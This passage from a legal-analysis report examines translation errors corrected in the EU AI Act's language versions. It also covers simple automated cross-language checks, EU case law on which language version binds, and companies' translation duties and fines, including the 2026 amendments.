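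Instructions for checking legal translations would also need different error categories. The detailed instructions in these tests list toxic language, safety risks, names, negation and numbers, but not missing exceptions or confused legal roles. The models also judged one sentence at a time, so they could not detect a defined term that changes from one article to another. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better, but the model judges described earlier also did poorly on omissions.

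### Simple checks for legal texts

Much of a law's content is regular enough for a program to compare without judging the whole meaning. For example, a program can extract the numbers from each article in two language versions and report any article where the lists differ. The following table shows five such checks applied to errors from earlier sections and to some invented ones.

| What to compare | Would catch | Would not catch |
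|---|---|---|
| Negations and exceptions | A missing "not" or "unless"; "innocent party" for "non-innocent party" | A "not" attached to the wrong verb |
| Numbers and units | 12 years for 12 months; 870.94 million dollars for $870,941 | Two deadlines that have changed places within an article |
| Defined terms | "Deployer" for "provider"; German "Betreiber" where the Act's term is "Akteur" | The right terms in the wrong roles |
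| Parties | "The deployer shall inform the provider" for the reverse | A change in what the provider must tell the deployer |
| Cross-references | The invented Article 81(1) in the Italian judgment | The right article number attached to the wrong condition |

Checking numbers and cross-references takes little more than a list of formats, such as the German "1.000" for one thousand. Checking defined terms takes an approved glossary and a program that recognises their grammatical forms. Checking the parties is hardest, because it means establishing who owes each duty to whom, and a passive sentence may not name anyone. A language model could list the duties and parties in each version, but a person would have to check the list.

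Negations cause the most false alarms. "A provider shall not release a system unless an assessor has approved it" could correctly become "a provider may release a system only if an assessor has approved it", which has no "not". French often uses two words, "ne" and "pas", for one negation, and sometimes uses "ne" with no negative meaning. A useful check would therefore compare a list of expressions for each language pair and send every mismatch to a person.

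An omission is easier to detect when it removes several of these items at once. If the exception is missing from the invented clause about high-risk systems, the translation loses "unless", "assessor", "Article 9" and "12 months", so at least three checks would flag the omission. If only "not" is missing, detection depends on one check. A missing sentence that contains none of these items would pass all five checks, so it also makes sense to compare the number and length of sentences in each paragraph. Even then, the missing "hold harmless" might go undetected in a long sentence unless the glossary included it.

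None of the checks in the table would detect that "usuarios" is the wrong word for drug users, or that a sentence sounds too informal for a statute. They also depend on the source being correct. When a law exists in many languages, a program can compare the versions and find one with a different number, but if the drafters made the mistake in the text that everyone translated, every version will have the same wrong number.

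A reader who does not know the source language can still make some of these comparisons. A compliance officer can check the article numbers, dates, percentages and amounts in a machine-translated AI law against the original, if both versions use the same numerals. This would expose an invented citation or a missing deadline, but the officer would still need someone who reads the source language to find a missing "not".

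## Errors corrected in the language versions of the EU AI Act

The EU's corrections are the best record of errors in an AI law, because each prints the faulty wording next to its replacement. The EU published the AI Act in 24 languages on 12 July 2024. Before a correction appears in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, the Council of the European Union sends the member states a file headed *Legislative Acts and Other Instruments*. The file of 17 September 2025 covers nine language versions. The file of 12 December 2025 covers Dutch and Slovenian, the one of 16 March 2026 covers Czech, and the one of 17 April 2026 covers Spanish and Dutch.

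The four files contain 45 corrections in 11 languages, counting each numbered point as one. Many are trivial. For example, the French text had "du systèmes" for "du système", a Czech sentence ended with two full stops, and the Dutch text had two paragraphs numbered 11. The table lists the errors that matter most, followed by three milder ones for comparison, all in English translation.

| Language | Provision | Wrong text | Corrected text | Effect of the error |
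|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Article 3(40) | … provided that it is an ancillary function … | … provided that it is not an ancillary function … | Reverses an exception |
| German | Article 111(2) | Deployers of older high-risk systems | Operators in relation to older high-risk systems | Denies other companies the relief for older systems |
| Dutch | Recital 19 | Online spaces fall within the scope | Online spaces do not fall within the scope | Makes websites look like public spaces |
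| Czech | Article 19(1) | Users keep the logs | Providers keep the logs | Puts a duty on the wrong party |
| Swedish | Article 3(3) | A provider has an AI system and markets it | A provider has an AI system developed and markets it | Replaces commissioning with possession |
| Slovenian | Article 17(1)(b) | Development, quality control and quality assurance | Design, design control and design verification | Removes a duty about design |
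| Hungarian | Articles 3(49), 73 and others | Serious unexpected event | Serious incident | Suggests that foreseen harms need no report |
| Slovak, Swedish | Article 51(2) | 1025 operations (probably) | 10²⁵ operations | Lowers a threshold to almost nothing |
| Irish | Article 51(2) | 10^25 operations | 10²⁵ operations | None, since only the notation differs |
| Spanish | Article 3(60) | "Ultra-impersonation" (for "deep fake") | "Ultra-forgery" | Suggests that only people count, not objects or places |
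| Slovenian | Article 3(63) | A model with "general usefulness" | A model with "generality" | Blurs the definition of a general-purpose AI model |

### Two missing negations

The Act defines a biometric categorisation system as an AI system that assigns people to categories on the basis of biometric data, such as facial images. It exempts a system that is both ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for objective technical reasons. The exemption might apply, for example, to an online shop's filter that sorts faces by shape so that customers can preview glasses. The German version left out "nicht" (not), so its definition covered only the systems that should have been exempt.

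| Ancillary? | Strictly necessary? | English version | German version of 2024 | Corrected German, read literally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Exempt | Covered | Exempt |
| Yes | No | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |
| No | Yes | Covered | Exempt | Covered |
| No | No | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |

The 2024 text gave the wrong result in all four cases. The corrected sentence is still awkward because it puts "nicht" before the ancillary function and leaves the second condition unchanged. A literal reader could think that the definition covers only systems that are strictly necessary but not ancillary, which would still be wrong in two of the four cases. A lawyer would probably apply "nicht" to both conditions together, but "es sei denn" (unless) would have been clearer because it covers both by itself. The Swedish version, EUR-Lex's *Europaparlamentets och rådets förordning (EU) 2024/1689*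 (2024), which includes later corrections, has a similar construction.

Several rules depend on this definition. Article 5 bans biometric categorisation systems that infer characteristics such as race or political opinions, and Article 50 requires deployers of permitted systems to inform the people exposed to them. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, eight months before the correction. Until then, the seller of a stand-alone product that guesses race from faces could have cited the German text to argue that the ban did not apply. A court that compared the other language versions would probably have rejected this argument, but a company that read only the German text would not have seen the discrepancy.

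The Dutch error is easier to notice. Recital 19 explains what the Act means by a publicly accessible space, a term that limits how the police may use live facial recognition. Its second-to-last sentence in Dutch stated that online spaces are covered "because they are not physical spaces". That reason makes no sense, and Article 3(44) defines a publicly accessible space as a physical place. Recitals explain a law but don't create duties, so this error probably did much less harm than the German one.

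### Rules for the wrong party

The official German text mistakenly used "Betreiber" (deployer) instead of "Akteur" (operator) in Article 111(2) and recital 177, the mix-up described earlier as a risk. "Akteur" also covers providers, importers and other companies in the supply chain.

As adopted, Article 111(2) applied the Act to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 only if the systems' design changed significantly after that date. The German version used "Betreiber" (deployers) for "operators", so only deployers had this protection. A bank could have kept using an old credit-scoring system, while the system's provider and importer would have had to meet the new requirements.

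The same wrong term appeared in recital 177, which calls on operators to take the steps needed for systems intended for public authorities to comply by 2 August 2030. The term covered only deployers, so it left out providers. The error therefore seemed to give providers more to do in one passage and less in another.

The Czech version of Article 19(1) had "uživatelé" (users) instead of "poskytovatelé" (providers). "User" was the Commission's original word for a deployer and is not a defined role in the final Act. The article requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the logs that the systems generate automatically, as far as the providers control them. These logs help investigators work out what a system did before an accident. A Czech provider could have concluded that keeping them was the customer's job. The error left providers without this duty and gave deployers a second one, since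 deployers already have a similar duty under Article 26.

The Swedish error concerns the definition of a provider, on which much of the Act depends. The English definition includes a body that "has an AI system or a general-purpose AI model developed" and markets it under its own name, with eight words between "has" and "developed". The Swedish text used "har", which expresses possession, and left out "developed". A company that bought a finished system and put it into service under its own name could have seemed to be its provider, with a provider's much longer list of duties. The wrong definition still covered most of the companies it should have covered, because a company that commissions a system usually also "has" it. The corrected text uses "låter utveckla", which means to have something developed.

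### A lost duty and a misleading term

Article 17 lists what a provider's quality management system must contain. Point (b) concerns the techniques and procedures for designing a high-risk system and for controlling and verifying the design. The Slovenian version of point (b) instead covered development, quality control and quality assurance, which the English version covers in point (c). The Slovenian text therefore probably stated that duty twice and omitted the duty about design. The error is hard to spot because the list has the right number of points and each of them makes sense.

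The Hungarian version mistranslated "serious incident", the term that triggers the reporting deadlines in Article 73, as "súlyos váratlan esemény" (serious unexpected event). Providers must report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days at most, or within 10 days if somebody has died and two days if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted. A provider whose risk assessment had predicted the harm might have decided that the deadlines did not apply because the event was not unexpected. The definition in Article 3(49) did little to clarify this, because it also began with an "unexpected event", although it covered malfunctions whether or not anyone had expected them.

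Correcting this term took 11 points and a full reprint of Article 73. One of the points also corrected a different mistake. The annual reports on regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised environments for testing AI systems, must cover incidents, but an extra word in the Hungarian version had limited this duty to serious incidents.

### The threshold for powerful models

Under Article 51(2), a general-purpose AI model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations on a computer). The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks. It also has extra duties to assess and reduce risks, unless it persuades the Commission that the model is an exception.

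The Council's September file corrects this number in three languages. The Irish version had "10^25", which programmers often write for the same number, so readers were unlikely to misunderstand it. The Slovak and Swedish errors have to be inferred, because plain-text copies of the file show "1025" both before and after the correction. The surrounding words are identical, so the correction must concern the position of the 25. EUR-Lex marks the Swedish paragraph as corrected and shows the 25 as an exponent. The original Swedish text therefore very probably had 1025 as an ordinary number, and the Slovak text probably did too.

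10²⁵ and 1,025 differ by a factor of about 10²². Training even a toy network takes more than 1,025 calculations, so every general-purpose model would have been above the threshold. Anyone who knows the field would recognise this as a misprint. But the exponent can disappear again when someone copies the corrected law into a plain-text tool. A program that compares numbers would then find "1025" in both texts and not flag an error.

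### How long the errors lasted

The German notice, *Berichtigung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689*, appeared in the Official Journal on 9 October 2025, almost 15 months after the Act was published. A Spanish notice, *Corrección de errores del Reglamento (UE) 2024/1689*, and the Swedish corrections have the same date. The Dutch recital was missing the word "not" for at least 17 months, and the Czech article named users for at least 20 months. The most recent correction on record is a Spanish notice published in the Official Journal on 4 May 2026, almost 22 months after the Act, which only removes two stray letters from a list of EU databases.

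Nearly all of this delay came before the Council circulated a file of corrections, while somebody still had to notice the error, report it or agree on the right wording. The Council then gave the member states three days to object to one of the files and eight days for each of the others. The September corrections took 22 days to get from the Council's file to the Official Journal, and the last Spanish ones took 17.

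How much the delay matters depends on when each rule applies. The duties for providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, so the Swedish threshold was wrong for about ten weeks while it was in force. The Czech error was found before the duty to keep logs applied. That duty was due to begin in August 2026, five months after the Council's file, and has since been postponed. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which the Official Journal published on 24 July 2026, amends the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, it postpones the obligations for high-risk systems and entered into force on 27 July. The amendment also exists in 24 languages, and any of these versions may contain new errors.

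Some of the corrections contain errors too. The Spanish sentence on deep fakes had "para para detectar" ("to to detect"). The correction replaced the word for "deep fake" in the preceding sentence but reprinted the doubled "para". In the Council's December file, the first Slovenian point replaces a phrase in recital 111 meaning "high-efficiency capabilities" with one meaning "high-impact capabilities". The fifth point then gives a corrected sentence from the same recital that still contains the old phrase, so applying the points in order would restore the error. The corrected Slovak threshold still pairs a feminine adjective with a masculine noun.

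A rough calculation gives an idea of how common the serious errors are. *Do Differences in the Language Versions of the AI Act Lead to Different … Interpretations?*, a corpus study of the Act, puts the German version at around 80,000 words. At 40 words per sentence, that is 2,000 sentences per version. If the drafters worked in English, there are 23 translations and about 46,000 translated sentences. The first eight rows of the table contain nine errors, counting Slovak and Swedish separately:

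46,000 / 9 ≈ 5,100

This is one known serious error per 5,100 sentences, with the errors in seven of the 23 translations. The true rate must be at least this high, since the calculation includes only errors that somebody has found. The calculation also includes the Dutch recital and the two misprinted thresholds, which few readers would have believed.

### Whether a machine made the errors

The Council's files describe these as "obvious errors" and give no cause for any of them. The likely causes depend on how the EU institutions translate, which is rarely from scratch. Translation software first searches a shared translation memory for similar sentences and shows the closest match. If there is no good match, the translator can start from an eTranslation draft or write a new sentence. Lawyer-linguists later revise the text of an act like this one and check that the language versions have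 the same legal meaning.

The 2023 survey of 24 institutions mentioned earlier found that about 80% of respondents used neural machine translation for legal work, so some of the Act's translators probably had machine drafts available. But the figure is not for the EU alone, and it measures how many people used machine translation rather than how much text they translated with it. It therefore can't establish how much of the Act began as machine output, or whether the German Article 3(40) did.

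Two of the errors look like reused text. In English, points (b) and (c) of Article 17(1) begin with the same words, "techniques, procedures and systematic actions to be used for". A translation memory would offer the translation of one as a near match for the other, and a translator who forgot to change the ending would produce the Slovenian error. Someone who accidentally skipped a line could make the same error. A neural system that translated point (b) by itself would be unlikely to give it the content of point (c).

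The Czech version's use of "users" instead of "providers" also suggests that the sentence was reused from an earlier translation. Another article in the Commission's proposal required users, in almost the same words, to keep the logs under their control. A translation memory containing the Czech version of the proposal could have supplied the sentence. A neural system is unlikely to have translated "provider" as "user", because "provider" is such a common word.

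Other errors could have been made by either a machine or a tired person. The English source of the Dutch sentence says that online spaces "are not covered" because they "are not physical spaces", and a system or a translator could drop one of the two negations. In German, "unless" became "sofern" and "nicht", several words apart, so one of them could be left out. The Swedish misreading of "has … developed" is perhaps the best candidate for a machine error, because it follows the start of the English phrase and sounds natural, but a person reading quickly could make the same mistake.

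Ordinary editing is enough to explain the other errors. Someone who started changing the plural "des systèmes" to the singular and stopped halfway would leave "du systèmes". Converting a file to another format can turn an exponent into ordinary digits. The Hungarian term meaning "unexpected event" appears so consistently that it was probably chosen by a person or taken from a glossary.

These explanations are all guesses from the wording. Translation programs commonly record whether the first draft of each sentence came from a translation memory, a machine or the translator, so the institutions could settle many cases if they kept those records. Outsiders could run the English sentences through translation systems from 2023 and 2024. If several systems left out the same "nicht", that would make machine error more likely but not prove it, while a human slip or a faulty translation memory would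 be more plausible if none did.

The evidence that revision failed is much firmer than the evidence about whether people or machines introduced the errors. All nine serious errors passed every check before publication, so a ban on machine drafts would not have been enough to prevent them unless it also changed how people revise.

### Corrections to earlier EU laws

In *Correction of Errors in Legal Acts of the European Union* (2024), Baryń and Kowalski reason that a mistake in every language version probably began in the original draft, which is usually in English, and that a mistake in only some versions points to translation. None of the four files on the AI Act includes English, so by this test the errors arose in translation or later editing. The test cannot show whether a person or software made an error, and it is imperfect for misprints, which can arise after the translators have finished.

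The same authors' account of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, provides a useful comparison. The law appeared in May 2016, before the Commission introduced eTranslation, although an older statistical system was already in use. It has needed three rounds of corrections:

| Date | Language versions | Corrections per version |
|---|---|---|
| 22 November 2016 | 4 | 1 to 4 |
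| 23 May 2018 | 24 | 15 in English, close to 80 in Slovenian |
| 4 March 2021 | 15 | 1 in Polish and in Slovak, 181 in Finnish |

EU laws had plenty of errors before neural translation. The GDPR has needed far more corrections than the AI Act has so far, though many of them only improved grammar or consistency. There has also been more time to find errors in the GDPR. Its third round of corrections came almost five years after publication, and the AI Act is less than two and a half years old. Finnish had the most corrections in that round but does not appear in any of the four AI Act files, possibly because the Finnish version is better this time or because nobody has yet checked it as thoroughly.

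One GDPR correction also changed a rule in the original English. An organisation had to appoint a data protection officer if its core activities involved large-scale processing of sensitive data "and" data about criminal convictions. The second round of corrections changed "and" to "or", two days before the law began to apply. Several translations had the same mistake, probably because the translators had faithfully copied it. Because the mistake was in the English text, a perfect translation by a person or a machine would have repeated it.

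Baryń and Kowalski also count the acts that the Commission adopts to correct its own rules. There were 8 in 2000, 11 in 2010, 19 in 2014, 27 in 2018 and 73 in 2022. The steepest rise came after the Commission introduced neural translation, but that may not be the cause. The count includes acts that correct errors in the original drafts and acts that also make ordinary amendments. The EU also had 11 official languages in 2000 and has 24 now, so each law has more translations that can contain errors. The count would also rise if readers checked the texts more carefully.

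Baryń, who works at the Commission, and Kowalski prefer this last explanation. Citing earlier work by Prieto Ramos, they treat the large number of corrections as a sign that the system for finding errors works, and consider the number acceptable for so much text. They may be right, but the number of corrections would rise whether translators made more mistakes or readers found more of the existing ones. To tell which happened, someone would have to check a random sample of EU laws from different years with the same care.

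Some errors last for years, such as one in the Romanian version of a 2003 law on energy taxes, which mistakenly excluded certain products until the Commission corrected it in December 2022. Another correction, from 2020, fixed the Danish, French and Slovak versions of rules on vehicle emissions, where translators had used one term for two very different fuel-related terms. The machine-translated share agreement described earlier had the same fault, but this doesn't prove that the emissions rules were machine-translated, since a person can also fail to notice that two terms differ.

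Unlike the Commission's correcting acts, corrigenda to laws of the Parliament and the Council, such as the AI Act, have no preamble explaining why the correction is necessary. They give the old and new wording and treat the new wording as if it had been there from the start. A preamble might not reveal whether software was involved, but it would be an obvious place to say so.

### Differences that no correction removes

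Corrigenda fix wording that the institutions accept is wrong, but two defensible translations can still differ in meaning. The corpus study of the Act's language versions examines whether the words for "accuracy" and "robustness" differ in this way, and whether any differences affect technical requirements and legal assessments. Both words matter to engineers because Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of each.

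The German text translates "accuracy" as "Genauigkeit", which can also mean exactness or precision, while the Swedish text uses "riktighet", which is closer to correctness. In machine learning, accuracy and precision are different measurements. Suppose a system screens 1,000 people for a condition that 10 of them have, and it flags 20 people, eight of whom have the condition. Its accuracy is 98.6%, because it classifies 986 of the 1,000 people correctly, but its precision is 40%, because only eight of the 20 people it flags have the condition.

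| Measurement | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct answers among all 1,000 people | 986 / 1,000 = 98.6% |
| Precision | Correct answers among the 20 people flagged | 8 / 20 = 40% |

An engineer who took "Genauigkeit" to mean precision would judge this system much more harshly than one who took it to mean accuracy. The rest of Article 15, the technical standards and the field's usual vocabulary should prevent most such misunderstandings. The risk is inferred from the vocabulary, not from a recorded dispute. If a dispute arose, a corrigendum would be of little use, because "Genauigkeit" is a normal German translation of "accuracy", not a mistake.

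## Which text binds and in what language companies must comply

All 24 language versions of the AI Act have equal legal force, so when the German and Swedish versions differ, no version prevails, including the English one. The Court of Justice of the European Union has to find one meaning for all of them. A company that follows its own language version can therefore break the law without knowing it. It can also break the law by mistranslating manuals and other documents, which the Act requires in languages that its staff may not read.

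### How 24 versions make one law

The EU treaties state that all their language versions are equally authentic. *The Multilingualism Paradox in EU Law* (Van der Jeught, 2025) points out that no such provision covers ordinary EU legislation. A 1958 regulation only requires the institutions to draft general laws in the official languages and to publish the Official Journal in them. The Court filled this gap in 1982 in CILFIT, where it treated all the versions as equally authentic and concluded that interpreting a provision involves comparing them.

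A language version becomes authentic when the institutions adopt and publish it, so one that began as an unrevised eTranslation draft would bind as fully as one that a lawyer-linguist wrote from scratch. Clément-Wilz, de Laforcade and Cennamo (2025), in *Translation in the European Union*, conclude that neural systems cannot yet fully meet the quality requirements of legal translation, especially for binding texts. They also report that the Court's lawyer-linguists have received suggestions from eTranslation and DeepL Pro since 2019. The Court's judgments are authentic only in the language of the case, so most people read them, including those on translation errors, in translations that may have begun as machine output.

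The Court's method dates from a 1967 judgment about a bus accident that injured Mr Van der Vecht, a Dutch worker employed in Belgium. The Dutch version of a social security regulation seemed to put him under Belgian insurance law, while the French, German and Italian versions did not. The preparatory documents existed only in French, so the Advocate General, who gives the Court an independent opinion, wanted to treat the French text as authoritative. The Court instead relied on the French, German and Italian versions together. By the same reasoning, a company cannot argue that the English version of the AI Act is authoritative because the drafters worked in English.

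If comparing the language versions does not settle the matter, the Court looks at the purpose of the rule and its place in the law as a whole. In principle, this cannot deprive clear and precise wording of all effect. But in a 1977 case about Irish milk, the Court acknowledged that a uniform interpretation may depart from the natural meaning of the words in one language. People who rely on that version alone may therefore misunderstand what the law requires.

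Under CILFIT, the highest national courts could decide a question of EU law without referring it to the Court of Justice only if the law's meaning left no reasonable doubt. They also had to compare the language versions first. The Court relaxed this standard in Consorzio Italian Management (2021). Monckton Chambers' *Preliminary references and the right of courts of last resort* (2021) explains that national courts need not examine every version. They must still take account of differences they know about, particularly if the parties have pointed them out and somebody has verified them.

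In practice, a company usually has to find the difference itself. A lawyer could use the simple programs described earlier to compare numbers, negations and defined terms across all 24 versions of an article, have translators check the mismatches, and present the confirmed ones to the court.

### Whether a company can rely on its own language

The Court's answer has depended on how the problem arose. The table lists five cases in which someone relied on a missing, wrong or unclear version.

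| Case | Problem with the version | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Röser (1986) | A German ban on mixing wine ingredients was ambiguous | The prosecution of a winemaker could go ahead |
| Skoma-Lux (2007) | The EU had not yet officially published the customs rules in Czech | The authorities could not enforce the rules against the importer |
| Endendijk (2008) | Dutch rules on tying up calves mentioned only chains | A farmer who used rope was guilty but received no penalty |
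| Heuschen & Schrouff (2008) | A Dutch customs rule did not expressly mention certain goods | The importer had to pay |
| On Air Media (2025) | A Romanian rule had "at least three years" for "less than three years" | Two companies kept their state aid |

In *Skoma-Lux sro v Celní ředitelství Olomouc* (2007), the EU Court of Justice decided that Czech authorities could not enforce EU customs rules against a company before the rules were officially published in Czech, even if the company had known about them. Customs officers had fined the company, a wine importer, for infringements in the spring of 2004, when the Czech Republic was joining the EU. The Czech text was already on the EU's legal website and available at customs offices, but the official Czech edition appeared only in August. The Court's press release *A list of articles prohibited on board aeroplanes cannot be enforced* (2009)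 announced a similar result for rules that the EU had not published at all.

An authority therefore cannot use a machine translation, however accurate, in place of a missing official version. A company that relies on a free translation tool to read the AI Act is not protected either. To claim a "legitimate expectation" under EU law, it must have received precise and consistent assurances from an authorised source, and a translation tool is not one.

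The On Air Media case is closer to the AI Act's problem, because the official version existed but was wrong. Two Romanian companies each received about €1,945 in pandemic aid. EU rules excluded companies in financial difficulty, with an exception for small firms that had existed for less than three years. The Romanian version reversed the exception, so it covered these two firms, which were 13 and 18 years old. The Commission corrected the Romanian text in March 2021, more than six years after the rules took effect, and Romania then asked for the money back.

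The Court decided that the correction applied from the day the original rules took effect. Otherwise, two incompatible versions would both have been valid law for six years. According to the Court's summary, the companies could still keep the money because the Romanian authorities had granted it, the Commission had approved the aid scheme, and the Romanian wording was clear enough that nobody could criticise the companies for failing to check the other languages.

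The two Dutch cases are hard to reconcile with this. Dirk Endendijk's rope was lawful on a natural reading of the Dutch word "kettingen" (chains), but the Court preferred other language versions, which used general words such as "tether". In the other case, the Dutch authorities had themselves long applied the faulty Dutch rule before they demanded payment from Heuschen & Schrouff, three years after the firm imported rice paper from Vietnam. An Amsterdam court thought nobody could expect a Dutch firm to read customs rules in other languages. The Court of Justice disagreed on the meaning of the rule, and in a related case it confirmed that the firm had been negligent because an experienced importer should have made enquiries.

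Van der Jeught (2026), in *The duty to compare language versions of EU law*, sees no objective reason to protect readers in one situation and not the other. He works at the Court, though the article gives only his own views. He proposes that the Court keep giving all language versions the same meaning, while national judges protect people who relied on a faulty version. The court in Zutphen did roughly this for Endendijk. It found him guilty but imposed no penalty, although the prosecutor had asked for a €250 fine. The court noted that he was a conscientious farmer whose case had helped clarify the law.

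Courts could instead ask whether a reasonably careful reader would have noticed the mistake. The legal scholar Michal Bobek doubted this test in 2009 because people would set the standard at different levels. On Air Media shows the difficulty, since a careful reader might have wondered why an aid scheme would favour old companies in trouble over new ones, yet the Court treated the wording as clear. Van der Jeught's solution is more predictable for the reader, but it is also more generous to companies that noticed an error and kept quiet, so a judge would still have to consider whether a company acted in good faith.

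### What this means for the German definition

Suppose that in Germany in September 2025, a company sold stand-alone software that guesses people's race from photographs. The German text of Article 3(40) was still missing the word "nicht", which seemed to put such products outside the ban. The correction came on 9 October, coincidentally the day of the On Air Media judgment.

The product was almost certainly illegal even before the definition was corrected. A court would compare the other language versions and consider the purpose of the ban, which would have applied to almost nothing under the uncorrected definition.

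The correction probably applies to September too, though this is slightly less certain. On Air Media concerned a correcting regulation, which is a new legal act, whereas the AI Act's errors were corrected by corrigenda, which have no explicit basis in the treaties. In practice, corrigenda have also been assumed to apply retroactively. But Bobek argued that a corrigendum that changes a law's substance should apply only to the future, and Van der Jeught cites Baryń and Kowalski for a similar view. Still, the Court's reasoning about two incompatible versions applies equally to corrigenda. Even without a correction, a court could reach the same result by comparing the language versions, as the Court did in Endendijk.

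Whether an authority could fine the company is less certain. Fines for banned practices have been possible since 2 August 2025, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Unlike the Romanian firms, the company had no official decision or approval to rely on. The German text also contained some evidence of the error, since recital 16 exempts ancillary features, which contradicts the faulty definition. The company's best argument would be that it was not negligent, or only slightly, because the Act requires authorities to consider negligence when they set a fine. Van der Jeught (2025) goes further for criminal cases, arguing that the accused should get the benefit of the doubt unless they acted in bad faith or could easily have spotted the error.

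### AI laws with one or two authentic texts

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Only the English and French texts are authentic. Under the general law of treaties, interpreters presume that both texts mean the same and, if they differ, adopt the meaning that best reconciles them in view of the treaty's purpose. This resembles the EU's approach, but checking is much easier because there is only one pair of texts to compare, rather than the 276 pairs among the EU's 24 versions.

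The disadvantage is that officials in most member countries work in neither language, so they may depend on translations that have no legal force. An error in one of these translations can end up in a national law that implements the convention. The convention binds states, so the error would normally affect a company only through that national law.

The AI laws of China and South Korea are harder for foreign companies to comply with because they bind only in Chinese and Korean. South Korea's main AI law, which took effect on 22 January 2026, also covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. A foreign company cannot use the Skoma-Lux argument against this law, because Korea never promised to publish its laws in English. An English translation can help readers, but the Korean text still applies if the translation is wrong.

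Some English translations call the Korean law the "AI Basic Act" and others call it the "AI Framework Act". This only makes the law harder to search for. Mistranslating the roles it defines is a greater risk. One Korean term literally means "AI-using business operator", but the law defines it as a business that offers products or services built on somebody else's AI. A translator who knows the EU's law might choose "deployer", which would make a European reader think of a bank that uses AI in its own work rather than a company that sells AI-based services to others.

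Two common Chinese expressions cause similar trouble. China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public "境内", literally "within the borders". Some English translations of Chinese laws keep the literal wording, while others add "mainland", which makes it explicit that Hong Kong and Macau are outside the scope. The second is "应当", which creates a duty in Chinese statutes, so the correct translation is "shall" or "must". Dictionaries often translate it as "should", which also appears in unofficial translations of laws. A company comparing two English versions of the same article may therefore find a duty in one and apparent advice in the other, and it needs someone who reads Chinese legal language to tell it which is right.

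### The documents a company must supply

The AI Act requires companies to communicate with customers and authorities in languages they understand. The main duties concern high-risk systems.

| Document | Who reads it | Required language |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Deployers | One they can understand. Recital 72 leaves it to each member state to determine which |
| Proof that the system complies, on request (Article 21) | The authority that asks | An official EU language that the member state indicates and the authority easily understands |
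| The same kind of proof from an importer (Article 23) | The authority that asks | One the authority easily understands |
| Declaration of conformity (Article 47) | Authorities in each country of sale | One they easily understand |
| Records requested by bodies that protect fundamental rights (Article 77) | Equality bodies and similar authorities | "Accessible language" |

In the declaration of conformity, the provider states that its system meets the Act's requirements. The declaration is short and the Act prescribes its contents, so a company can have a professional check it in every language at little cost. Instructions for use are longer, and errors in them are more dangerous because the instructions must explain the system's limits, known risks and the human oversight it needs. Article 13 requires them to be complete and correct as well as clear, so a translation that omits an exception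 does not comply, even if it reads fluently.

Companies will be most tempted to use raw machine output when responding to requests under Article 21. A provider need not keep its whole technical file in every language, but an authority can ask for the relevant documents at any time, possibly in a language that nobody at the company reads. At the rate assumed earlier for illustration, one critical error per 1,000 sentences, a machine translation of a 10,000-sentence file would contain about ten critical errors. A member state could avoid much of this problem by accepting English, which Article 21 allows if the authority easily understands it.

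The Act requires translations of these documents to be correct and understandable to the reader. It neither forbids machine translation nor requires a certified translator.

### Who bears the risk of a wrong translation

Mostly the company that supplies the document. These four situations show where the line probably runs:

| What happened | Who bears the risk | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|
| A provider machine-translates its manual and loses a warning | The provider | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
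| A provider's translated reply to an authority leaves out a failed test | The provider | €7.5 million or 1% of turnover |
| A provider supplies a correct manual in the required language, but a deployer works from its own faulty machine translation | The deployer, which must follow the provider's instructions | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| A provider supplies correct documents, but the authority mistranslates them | The authority | None for the provider |

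The fine in the second row comes from Article 99(5), which covers "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in reply to a request. Mistranslated or omitted text can make a reply incorrect or incomplete. The article has no exception for errors that software introduced.

A company could still argue that it was not at fault. In Deutsche Wohnen (2023), the Court decided that authorities can fine a company under the GDPR only if it broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The AI Act, like the GDPR, lists intention and negligence among the factors for setting a fine, so the Court may well reach the same result. This would help a company that hired a qualified reviewer who missed one word, but it would do little for a company that sent unchecked output in a language none of its staff could read, which is probably negligent in itself.

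Disclaimers are unlikely to help much either. A note that "the English version prevails" may settle a dispute between a provider and its customer, but the provider must still give the authority correct information in the language the Act requires. A contract with a translation agency might let the provider recover some of its losses, but the provider would still be liable for the fine.

Injured customers may have a separate claim. The EU's new product liability directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under it, software counts as a product, and courts consider its instructions when deciding whether it is defective. If a translated manual omits a safety warning and someone is hurt as a result, that person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was negligent.

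### What the 2026 amendments changed

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 did not change the wording of Articles 13, 21 and 47, but it changed when and to whom they matter, and what a mistake can cost. The amended text, in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones the rules for high-risk systems in listed areas, such as recruitment and policing, to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, begin on 2 August 2028. The postponement does not mention the part of the Act that contains Article 47, so the duty to translate declarations already formally applies. It has little effect yet because a declaration confirms compliance with requirements that have not begun.

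These language duties may not apply to some products at all. AI in machinery now falls mainly under the EU's machinery law, which has its own rules on the language of instructions. For other regulated products, the Commission can limit certain requirements, including those in Articles 13 and 21, if product law already gives equal or better protection. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the reason is to reduce paperwork and duplication without reducing protection. A manufacturer will therefore have to check two laws to see which language its manual must be in.

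The amendments also lower the maximum fine for "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the definition of a small or medium-sized business but have fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover or assets. For incorrect information, the limit works as follows:

| Company | 1% of turnover | Fixed amount | Which applies | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, turnover €2 billion | €20 million | €7.5 million | The higher | €20 million |
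| Large, turnover €300 million | €3 million | €7.5 million | The higher | €7.5 million |
| Small mid-cap, turnover €100 million | €1 million | €7.5 million | The lower | €1 million |

Before the amendment, the company in the last row would have faced a fine of up to €7.5 million. Small and medium-sized businesses already had the lower limit.

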